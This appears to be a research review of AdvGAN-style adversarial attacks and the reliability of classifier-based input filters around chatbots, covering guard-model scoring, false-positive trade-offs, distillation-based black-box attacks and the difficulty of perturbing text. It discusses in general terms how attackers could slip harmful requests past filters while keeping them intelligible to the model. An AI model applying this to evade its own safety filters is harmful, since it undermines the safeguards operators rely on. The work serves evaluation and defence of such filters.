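# AdvGAN-style adversarial attacks and the reliability of input filters around chatbots

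## Input filters, adversarial examples and GANs

An input filter is a program that checks what a user types into a chatbot before the language model receives it, and blocks messages that look harmful. Many such filters are machine-learning classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, here "safe" and "unsafe". Classifiers are known to make mistakes when someone alters an input in the right way. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, a method that trains a neural network to produce such alterations for image classifiers. Whether the same idea works on chatbot filters, and how reliable those filters are, depends on how a filter identifies harmful messages and on what an attacker would have to achieve.

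### One message through a chatbot

When a user sends a question, the input filter either blocks it and returns an error or a stock reply, or passes it unchanged to the language model. The model then answers or declines, because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Many services add an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. Both filters are guardrails, which are checks that a developer places around a model to stop harmful requests or answers. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt and LLM is the large language model.

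A message can end in four ways, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) count separately in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses it, the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets an answer. The first three can look much alike to the user. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, similarly distinguishes a system-level refusal, where the service returns an error or nothing, from a model-level refusal, where the model writes an apology. It reports no sign of a working filter in any of the open-source models tested, but a filter is usually something an operator installs around a model, not part of the model itself.

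### From text to a score, and from a score to a verdict

A guard model is a trained classifier used as a filter. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe in detail how they built Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, in the paper *Llama Guard*. They started from a small general-purpose language model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and trained it further on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's testers labelled. For each check, the guard receives a text with four parts: the task (assess the user's message or the chatbot's), a numbered list of forbidden categories with plain descriptions, the conversation, and instructions on the form of the answer. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line listing the categories the message violates.

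Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The operator can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a harmfulness score and block every message whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for Bangla, uses a much simpler classifier and states its full rule: refuse a message if its unsafe score is at least 0.43, send it for review if the classifier is too uncertain about its class, and otherwise allow it. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harm. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), the guard writes a short assessment, and a pattern-matching program extracts a label of safe, unsafe or controversial from it. This design has no threshold to adjust, but someone still has to decide how to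 handle controversial messages.

A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the message is harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, and that their scores matched their actual accuracy poorly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The operator therefore cannot deduce the right threshold from the meaning of the score. It is more sensible to try several thresholds on labelled messages and count the mistakes.

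An input filter will make mistakes at any threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, with a threshold of 0.5. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the filter blocked it. A question about how to shoot a local politician scored 0.47 and got through. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would block the question about the politician, but lowering it to 0.40 would also block a question from someone who wants to stage a massacre for a television show, which scored 0.41. Raising it above 0.59 would let the question about suicide through, along with more harmful questions. No threshold sorts all three questions correctly, because the harmful one scored between the two harmless ones.

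Most messages score far from the threshold. In the same study, the average score was 0.98 for AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, and 0.14 for the harmless half of XSTest, which consists of innocent questions with alarming words. XSTest's unsafe questions averaged 0.87, and many more of them got through as the threshold rose. The choice of threshold may therefore matter much more for requests that need careful reading than tests on blunt requests suggest.

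### What a false positive rate means at scale

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter blocks. Even a low rate can mean many blocked messages when traffic is high. If a chatbot receives one million harmless messages a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 1,000 of them, and one with a rate of 1% blocks 10,000.

If the traffic also includes 1,000 harmful messages (a made-up figure), a filter that catches 96% of them blocks 960. At the 1% false-positive rate, it blocks 10,960 messages in total, so fewer than one in eleven is harmful. At the 0.1% rate, nearly half are. The filter catches the same share of harmful messages in both cases, but at the 1% rate it blocks ten times as many harmless ones. These false positives limit how low an operator can set the threshold.

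Xin and colleagues tested six filters on 417 harmful and 417 harmless prompts, none of which used a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general OpenAI model acting as a filter | 99% | 14% |

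PromptGuard caught every harmful prompt, but only by flagging every prompt, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. PromptGuard and InjecGuard both look for manipulated prompts more than for harmful topics, so this test probably understates how well both work. The harmless prompts were also unusually hard to classify because each shared its topic with a harmful one. For example, a tutorial on the history of bomb technology might be paired with a tutorial on making a bomb. Everyday traffic contains far fewer of these near misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points when a filtered system was measured on real traffic. Newer guards still make mistakes on the hard cases. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026)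 reports a guard that caught 96.7% of unsafe prompts on a similar test but also flagged 9.05% of the safe ones.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

All of these errors are accidental. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while its meaning to a person stays the same. The alteration is called a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after the addition of a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

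A classifier f receives an input x whose true class is y. The attacker looks for a second input x′, close to x, for which f(x′) is not y. For images, "close" usually means that the pixel values differ only slightly. For text, it has to mean something like "says the same thing", which is much harder to measure. An attacker facing an input filter has a narrower goal, which is to get an unsafe input classified as "safe".

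How hard it is to find such an input depends on what the attacker knows about the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show how a defence holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and observe outputs but knows little or nothing else about the system. The document calls anything in between a gray-box attack.

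Earlier methods needed access to the target model's internals every time they produced an adversarial example. AdvGAN needs that access only while the attacker trains the network that produces the perturbations, a new category of attack that Xiao and colleagues called semi-whitebox. For targets whose internals they couldn't access at all, they trained a distilled model, a local copy that learns to imitate the target's outputs, and attacked the copy.

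Chatbot filters fall at both ends of this range. Meta published Llama Guard's weights, so anyone can inspect them. An outsider testing a company's private filter sees at most that something blocked the message, and may not know which component did.

### Generative adversarial networks

The "GAN" in AdvGAN stands for generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2014 paper *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce realistic data. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into fake samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The other, the discriminator, receives real and fake samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving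 because the other does.

The contest has a single score, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate that x is real, and G(z) is the fake that the generator makes from the random input z. If the discriminator gives every real sample 0.9 and every fake 0.1, both terms equal log 0.9 and V is about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and gives every sample 0.5, both terms equal log 0.5 and V is about −1.39. Training alternates between small adjustments to the discriminator and to the generator. The generator learns from gradients, which measure how the discriminator's estimate would shift if each number in the fake sample changed slightly, so in effect it gets a correction for every pixel in an image.

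Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if the networks could represent any function, the generator's best possible outcome would be to match the real data exactly, leaving the discriminator's output at one half everywhere. They acknowledged that this guarantee does not extend to real networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise explains that when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, the usual conditions for convergence to a global solution fail, and the standard training methods are practical but carry no guarantee. The 2014 paper already describes how a generator can produce nearly the same sample over and over when its training runs too far ahead of the discriminator's.

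The word "adversarial" has been confusing from the start because it describes both GANs and attacks. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to fool a discriminator that exists only to make the fakes more realistic, whereas an adversarial example fools a finished classifier that somebody relies on. AdvGAN combines the two. It uses a discriminator to make the altered image look natural and trains against a separate target classifier to produce the error the attacker wants. "Adversarial training" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean training a GAN, but below it means, as it does for Wiyatno and colleagues, training a classifier on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

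### The two conditions for an evasion

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier gives the wrong label, but an attacker who gets past a chatbot's input filter still needs a useful answer from the model behind it. The attacker's message must therefore pass the filter and still convey the request to the model.

Altering a message enough to hide a request from the filter may also garble it for the model, but if the change is light enough to keep the request clear, the filter may detect it just as easily. This constraint is weaker for images, since a perturbed photograph of a panda only has to keep looking like a panda. A perturbed message has to keep a specific request intact when two different systems process it, and one of them, the filter, must fail to detect the harm.

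Even when the model understands the request, its refusal training may stop it from answering, and any output filter may block the answer. Xin and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if neither the input filter nor the output filter flags anything and a judge finds that the response the user receives is harmful and serves the attacker's goal. They add that earlier evaluations tested the model alone, without filters.

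Their figures show that testing only a model's refusals, or only the filters around it, can be misleading. One attack got harmful output from Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 99% of cases, but OpenAI's moderation service flagged all of the attack's prompts at the input. Testing refusals alone would have overstated the threat. Another attack, against the open model Qwen2.5-7B, got past the same service at both input and output in 27% of cases, but it never produced an answer that the judge counted as harmful, so testing the filters alone would also have given a false alarm.

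The number of harmful prompts a model answers can overstate how much harmful help it gives. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a response as an answer if a keyword search found no refusal in it. When one of them read a random sample of 40 answers that an unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts, six were safe. Models can also answer less accurately after a jailbreak overcomes their refusals. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found accuracy losses of up to 92% on mathematics questions that they had trained models to refuse.

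### Why a method for images comes up at all

One reason to take AdvGAN seriously here is that a guard model is a classifier with a score and a threshold, and AdvGAN is a general method for pushing a classifier's score the wrong way. Text classifiers are also vulnerable in principle. Wiyatno and colleagues mention an early case study on SpamBayes, an email spam filter, and Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have since devised every main class of attack for text models too.

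AdvGAN is hard to apply to text because it relies on small, smooth changes. Gradients can show whether to make a pixel 1% brighter, but a word can only be replaced or left alone. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that GANs need to differentiate through the data they produce, "and thus cannot model discrete data". Researchers have since found ways around that, with mixed success. Nobody appears to have published a test of AdvGAN itself against a deployed chatbot filter, so any judgment about the threat has to rest on AdvGAN's results with images and related methods' results with text.

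## How AdvGAN works and what it achieved on image classifiers

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues entered AdvGAN in a public contest for attacks on a digit classifier, and they published the paper the following year. They tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and 100 larger photographs of the kind in ImageNet, a big public image collection. AdvGAN fooled ordinary classifiers almost every time, but it did far worse against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training.

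### Three networks and one objective

The target classifier, f, is a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The generator, G, takes an ordinary image x and produces a perturbation G(x), a grid of numbers the same size as the image. The altered image, x + G(x), goes to f, which assigns it a class, and to the discriminator, D, which estimates how likely it is to be real. D also receives real images from x's class. If x is a handwritten 3, D must distinguish altered 3s from real ones, so G does better when its altered image still looks like a 3.

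One formula combines everything the attacker wants:

L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge

Training adjusts D to increase L and G to decrease it. The attacker chooses the weights α and β, which set how much a realistic look and a small perturbation matter relative to fooling f.

The first term measures how far f is from making the mistake the attacker wants:

L_adv = average of ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)

Here t is the wrong class the attacker has picked, and ℓ_f is the loss, the measure of error used to train f. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to t. This loss falls from about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 to about 0.105 when the probability is 0.9. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can instead push the prediction away from the true class, but Xiao and colleagues concentrate on the harder, targeted version.

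The second term is the usual GAN contest, with the altered image in place of a fake made from random numbers:

L_GAN = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

G can influence only the second half, which falls as D's estimate for the altered image rises.

The third term keeps the perturbation small:

L_hinge = average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The size of a perturbation, ‖G(x)‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The penalty is zero if the size is c or less, and otherwise equals the amount by which it exceeds c. Because this penalty discourages large perturbations but doesn't rule them out, Xiao and colleagues also set a hard limit on the change to any single pixel for their comparisons. The limit was 0.3 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255.

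G learns from f by way of gradients. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, write the correction that reaches G's weights θ as a product of three rates of change:

∂L_adv/∂(x + G(x)) × ∂(x + G(x))/∂G(x) × ∂G(x)/∂θ

The first factor is how much the loss would change if each pixel of the altered image changed slightly. The attacker needs f's internals during training to compute it. The last factor is how much each weight in G affects the perturbation. The middle factor equals 1, because the perturbation is added to the image, so any small change in the perturbation changes the altered image by the same amount. A text generator has to find a substitute for this step.

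### A trade-off in numbers

Suppose that G could produce either of two perturbations for the same image. With perturbation A, the classifier assigns the target class a probability of 0.9, but D assigns only a 0.2 probability that the image is real, and the perturbation exceeds the size limit by 0.5. With perturbation B, the target class has a probability of only 0.6, but D's estimate is 0.5, which is chance level, and the perturbation stays within the limit. The table uses natural logarithms and leaves out log D(x), which G cannot affect.

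| | L_adv | log(1 − D) | L_hinge | Total if α = β = 1 | Total if α = β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | −0.223 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.511 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.182 | 0.442 |

Training favours the perturbation with the lower total loss. With both weights at 1, that is B, which is hard to notice and only just fools the classifier. With both at 0.1, it is A, which fools the classifier thoroughly but is noticeable.

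In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. It takes the highest score among the other classes, subtracts the score of t, and counts anything below zero as zero. The loss is therefore zero once t has the highest score, and it doesn't reward making f more confident in t after that. A and B both give t more than half the probability, so both would have an adversarial loss of zero, and B would have the lower total loss at any positive weights. Xiao and colleagues also replaced the logarithms in the GAN term with squared errors, which makes training more stable but doesn't change this result.

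This cut-off can keep an altered image from turning into a real example of the target class. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, trained a related generator with and without a similar cut-off. Without it, 1s and 7s meant to be misclassified as 2s grew spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s, so a classifier that labelled them as 2s may have been right.

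### What a trained generator saves

Most earlier attacks start afresh for every image. The quickest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works out how each pixel affects the classifier's error and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of ℓ_f(x, y) with respect to x)

Optimisation attacks search over many steps for a small perturbation that produces the label the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples in 0.06 seconds with FGSM, more than three hours with the optimisation attack and under 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN. The AdvGAN figure excludes the time spent training the generator.

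That is a ratio of more than a million to one, but three hours for 1,000 images is about 11 seconds an image, which is fast enough for an attacker with a single image to alter. Speed matters more to someone who needs adversarial examples in bulk, such as a developer doing adversarial training, a use that Xiao and colleagues suggest. The margin over faster methods is much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues timed their own refinement of AdvGAN with Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier, it produced 335.5 images a second, compared with 176.5 for FGSM. The rate was 5.5 for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps while staying within a size limit.

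The larger advantage for an attacker is that a trained generator needs no further access to the target model. However, the objective fixes one target class t, so each additional class requires another generator. TTP, a later generator attack, needs a separate generator for every combination of target label and source model. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that covering 1,000 labels and four source models would take 4,000 generators, which it calls computationally prohibitive.

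AdvGAN was not the first network to produce adversarial examples in one pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had already trained networks to do it against MNIST classifiers and a large ImageNet classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes their objective, for a transforming network g, as

βL_X(g(x), x) + L_y(f(g(x)), f(x))

L_X is the distance between the altered image and the original. L_y pushes the classifier's output towards the target class while changing the rest of that output as little as possible. One version of g produces a perturbation, like AdvGAN's generator, and another redraws the whole image. Neither version has a discriminator, so the altered image is kept only numerically close to the original. Hu and Tan, also in 2017, had used a GAN to disguise malware. Xiao and colleagues brought the discriminator to images and added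 a new way of attacking a classifier whose internals they could not inspect.

### Attacking through a copy

When the target, b, is a black box, Xiao and colleagues train G against a distilled copy of it, f. In the simpler version, static distillation, they send ordinary images to b, record its outputs, and train the copy to minimise

average of H(f(x), b(x))

where H is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. They drew these images from data that b had not trained on, since a real attacker would probably not have b's training set. They then attack the copy as if it were the target and try the results on b.

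The weakness of this is that the copy has only ever imitated b on ordinary images. G looks for unusual images on which the copy errs, and nothing guarantees that b errs on them too. Dynamic distillation deals with this by alternating two steps:

1. Keep the copy fixed, and train G and D against it with the full objective.
2. Keep G fixed, send its altered images to b, and retrain the copy on b's outputs for these as well as for the ordinary images.

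Each round corrects the copy exactly where G has been exploiting it. The table gives results for three small digit classifiers (A, B and C) and two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with attack success rates in the last three columns.

| Target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Semi-white-box | Black-box, dynamic copy | Black-box, static copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
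| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.4% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

Dynamic distillation helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on model C, probably because the local copy had the same architecture as model C, so even a static copy was a good stand-in. Xiao and colleagues summarize the gain on MNIST as a rise from 30% to above 90%, but the 30% comes from model A, where the static copy did worst.

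The AdvGAN paper also claims that the method attacks black boxes "without depending on transferability", meaning without relying on an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. That seems too strong, because G still trains only against a copy of the target, and the attack works to the extent that mistakes on the copy carry over to the target. Dynamic distillation makes them carry over much more often, but it requires fresh queries to the target in every round and a target that returns usable outputs. An outsider has far less to train a copy on when the target is a private chatbot filter.

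### Does the discriminator earn its place?

Xiao and colleagues tested the objective by removing or replacing parts of it. On MNIST, with the same limit on pixel changes in each test, attacks trained with the full objective succeeded 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator's term, the rate fell to 91.1%. When they also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on the size of the perturbation, which is close to what Baluja and Fischer had used, it fell to 86.2%.

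The drop from 98.3% to 91.1% is a little surprising, because the discriminator is meant to make the images look natural, and an extra constraint would normally lower the success rate. Perhaps the discriminator steadies the training. The finding does not seem to be general, though. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) applied a successor of AdvGAN to face recognition and concluded that the discriminator is "an unnecessary computational burden" if the aim is only noise that people can't see.

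The evidence that AdvGAN's images look natural comes from a study of 100 of the larger photographs. Xiao and colleagues altered each one to make Inception-v3 choose a randomly selected wrong class, and succeeded every time. They then showed 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, pairs of original and altered images, each pair for two seconds, and asked which image looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 judgments, about what guessing would give.

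This shows that the altered photographs passed for real ones at a glance, but it is little evidence about the discriminator. Each pixel in this test could change by at most 0.01, a thirtieth of the limit for MNIST, and almost any perturbation that small would be hard to see. The MNIST digits could change much more, but there was no comparable study of them. Xiao and colleagues mention that the perturbation in the black-box examples somewhat "highlighted" the original digit.

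### Against classifiers with adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues next tested adversarial examples made against the original, undefended networks on versions of the same networks that had undergone one of three kinds of adversarial training. The simplest kind trains the network on FGSM examples. Ensemble training adds FGSM examples made against two other architectures, and iterative training uses examples from an attack that takes many small steps.

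| Training | Model A | Model B | Model C | ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.0% | 7.2% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Iterative | 5.6% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% |

These are AdvGAN's success rates in the semi-white-box setting. Against model C, for example, the rate fell from 98.3% to between 12.6% and 18.7%. The paper instead stresses that AdvGAN beat FGSM and the optimisation attack, which it did in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was model B with iterative training, where FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. In the black-box test on MNIST, AdvGAN had a clear lead, with success rates of 10.3% to 12.2%, while the other two attacks reached no more than 3.5%. On CIFAR-10 it beat FGSM by less than two and a half percentage points.

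The attacker in these tests did not know about the defences. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model, and it limits what the table can show about the defences. An attacker who knew about the adversarial training would target the defended network directly. FGSM training in particular may look more effective here than it is. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that researchers once thought it withstood white-box attacks, then found that it worked partly by hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which other attacks could get round.

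The CIFAR-10 networks with iterative training seem to be the weakest in the table, and FGSM and the optimisation attack also scored highest against them, at over 21% on the ResNet. These attacks work very differently, so the networks may just be making more mistakes overall. Training for robustness tends to lower ordinary accuracy, and *VanillaBench* (2026) sets out to measure that loss across dozens of robust models. If these networks do make more mistakes overall, part of the 29.5% would be errors that AdvGAN did not cause.

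### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's entry in a contest better shows how it performs against a serious defence. For *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They published its architecture and training code but kept its weights secret. Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The organisers ran these through the network and ranked the attacks by its accuracy, with lower accuracy meaning a better attack.

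AdvGAN placed first among the black-box entries, leaving the network with 92.76% accuracy. The network still classified 9,276 of the 10,000 images correctly, so AdvGAN fooled it on at most 7.24%. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as the attack's success rate. The runner-up, which attacked three independently trained copies of the network, left it with 93.54% accuracy, a difference of 78 images.

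AdvGAN's white-box figure of 88.93% is also remaining accuracy, this time for a robust network whose weights Madry and colleagues had published. Even though the attacker had full access to the defended network, it still classified almost nine in ten images correctly. Its accuracy was 95.23% under FGSM, 93.66% under PGD and 91.69% under the optimisation attack.

AdvGAN's lead over PGD may partly reflect how many attempts PGD was given. When Madry and colleagues released the secret network and opened a white-box ranking in November 2017, a 100-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 92.52%. The same attack with 50 random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. The two networks are not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the extra starting points seem to have closed most of the gap. The lowest accuracy any later submission achieved was 88.00%, in August 2021, and the organisers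 stopped taking entries in 2022.

### Later generators

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019), the first direct successor, changed the generator's input. G receives random noise and the target's internal features for an image, taken from a late layer, instead of the image itself. The reasoning is that these features are easier to disturb than pixels. This change raised the reported success rate from 94.7% to 97.2% against the undefended ResNet, and from 16.03% to 29.36% against the same network with FGSM training.

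AdvGAN++ gives up much of AdvGAN's appeal, because the attacker needs part of the target network for every new image. The comparison between their results is also not quite fair, because AdvGAN++ aims for any wrong label, while AdvGAN's figures come from a paper about targeted attacks. Mangla and colleagues also list AdvGAN's success rate on model C as 97.9%, where Xiao and colleagues reported 98.3%, and they appear to have swapped AdvGAN's figures for ensemble and iterative training. AdvGAN++ still leads after these figures are corrected, though its lead on undefended model C shrinks to 0.1 percentage points.

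Attacks on undefended networks have little room to improve. *AI-GAN* (2020) reports average success rates of 99.14% and 98.50% on two MNIST models, practically the same as AdvGAN's. Researchers have since worked mostly on transfer, where the attacker trains on one network and attacks another without querying it.

AdvGAN's success against classifiers it was not trained on varies widely. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one ImageNet classifier at a time and averaged its success rate over seven others, three of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The average was 63.8% when the source was Inception-v3, but 17.3% when it was ResNet-50, at almost the same perturbation size. They attribute the problem to AdvGAN making its whole perturbation in one step, with too little control over it. Running the generator repeatedly does not help by itself, because each pass treats the last altered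 image as a new original and the perturbation grows.

Their version, PAR-AdvGAN, gives the generator both the current altered image and the original, and penalises distance from the original at every step. This raised the two averages to 72.8% and 63.8%. But plain AdvGAN did better with a third source network and the largest perturbations, averaging 73.7% against 57.2% for PAR-AdvGAN.

Other researchers changed the generator's training objective, a progression that *NAT* (2025) describes. An early method, GAP, trained a generator to maximise the classifier's error on the true label, and CDA refined that loss. Later, LTP and BIA instead trained the generator to push the altered image's internal features away from the original's, because different networks may share intermediate features even where their final layers differ. NAT narrows the target to individual neurons.

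The approach is still in use. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a reusable attack model against programs designed to recognise AI-made images.

### How robust image models have held up

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) suspected that many published comparisons of transfer attacks were unfair, so in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* they ran more than a hundred of these attacks under the same conditions. Some were no better than established baselines. The table compares FGSM with two generators, LTP and GE-AdvGAN (a later variant of AdvGAN), and with DRA, which has no generator but retrains the attacker's local model before attacking it. Convolutional networks are the older standard design for image classifiers, and transformers are the newer one. The denoiser tries to clean the image before a classifier receives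 it.

| Attack | Ordinary convolutional networks | Ordinary transformers | Adversarial training | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| LTP | 98.4–99.8% | 53.5–98.4% | 41.1% | 97.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1–90.3% | 12.1–37.8% | 41.2% | 73.5% |
| DRA | 94.3–97.8% | 75.3–88.7% | 70.8% | 93.2% |

A good generator is very effective against ordinary networks, and the denoiser that stopped most FGSM examples had little effect on LTP's. But against adversarially trained networks, LTP and GE-AdvGAN did only about one percentage point better than FGSM, a one-step method from 2014. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, and even weak attacks score near 40%, so much of that 40% is probably the defended model's ordinary error rate.

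DRA is the exception to the defence's success. It reached 70.8% by improving the local model, so the barrier that stopped the generators does not stop every attack.

Tests on other robust models gave similar results. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tried several generators on eight robust ImageNet models and got success rates between about 5% and 26%, with its own method scoring highest. Robust models now have a public leaderboard, RobustBench. *VanillaBench* counts 98 entries for CIFAR-10 alone, published between 2018 and 2024, under the same pixel limit of 8 out of 255 that Xiao and colleagues used. RobustBench scores them with AutoAttack, the standard test of an image model's robustness, which runs a fixed set of four attacks on each image separately and uses no trained generator.

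All of these defences face an attacker who may change each pixel only slightly. Tsai attacked the MNIST challenge's robust network without that limit, using a generator that draws a new digit from random numbers and a requested class. It succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 10.38% for the best ranked attack that kept to the limit. Tsai concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, and a person still has to check that each drawing shows the requested digit. But an attacker facing a chatbot filter has much the same freedom as Tsai's generator, because a message doesn't have to stay close to any original as long as it still makes the request.

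## Experiments with trained generators on text and other discrete inputs

AdvGAN's generator adds a small number to every pixel of an image, and the target's gradients show which way to adjust each one. Neither step works for choosing words. Researchers have built generators that work around this limitation and tested them on a spam filter, news and film-review classifiers, and malware detectors. Fooling the classifier was often easier than preserving the text's meaning, and some of the highest success rates come from experiments that did not check whether the meaning had changed.

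### Why a perturbation does not work on words

A computer stores text as a list of numbers, one for each word. Adding 1 to a pixel value makes the pixel slightly brighter, but adding 1 to a word's number gives an unrelated word, perhaps turning "good" into "goat". Text classifiers therefore convert each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. An attacker can perturb a vector, but the result almost never matches a real word. The attacker then has to substitute the nearest word, which may undo the effect. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, tried this with FGSM on a film-review classifier. It succeeded on 25.7% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 36.2% of IMDB reviews.

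The same problem arises when a generator writes its own text and has to choose each word. Suppose it gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "good", 0.3 for "fine" and 0.2 for "bad", then picks the most probable. If training raises "fine" to 0.31, the output is still "good" and the classifier's score does not change. The gradient is zero except at the point where "fine" overtakes "good" and the output jumps. In the product of three factors that trains AdvGAN, the middle factor equals 1 because the perturbation is added directly to the image. Here that factor is zero or undefined, so no correction reaches the generator's weights.

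Even with a usable gradient, the attacker would need a substitute for the limit on pixel changes. A photograph of a panda still shows the same panda if no pixel has changed by more than 1%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable in this way. In their example, changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" replaces only one word but changes the meaning of the line. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word and still make the same request.

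Most attack programs use an automatic similarity score to judge whether a changed text keeps its meaning, and their success rate depends heavily on the cut-off chosen for that score. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two well-known word-swapping attacks preserved the meaning, and the ratings averaged 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 means "agree". When the researchers tightened the cut-offs on one of the attacks to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. These attacks search for swaps in one text at a time and don't train a generator, but a generator's success rate also depends on the cut-off.

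*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, with results somewhat more favorable to the attacks. In it, 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants correctly identified the sentiment of 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4% for two of them, little better than chance, and 87.5% for the best, about the same as for unaltered text.

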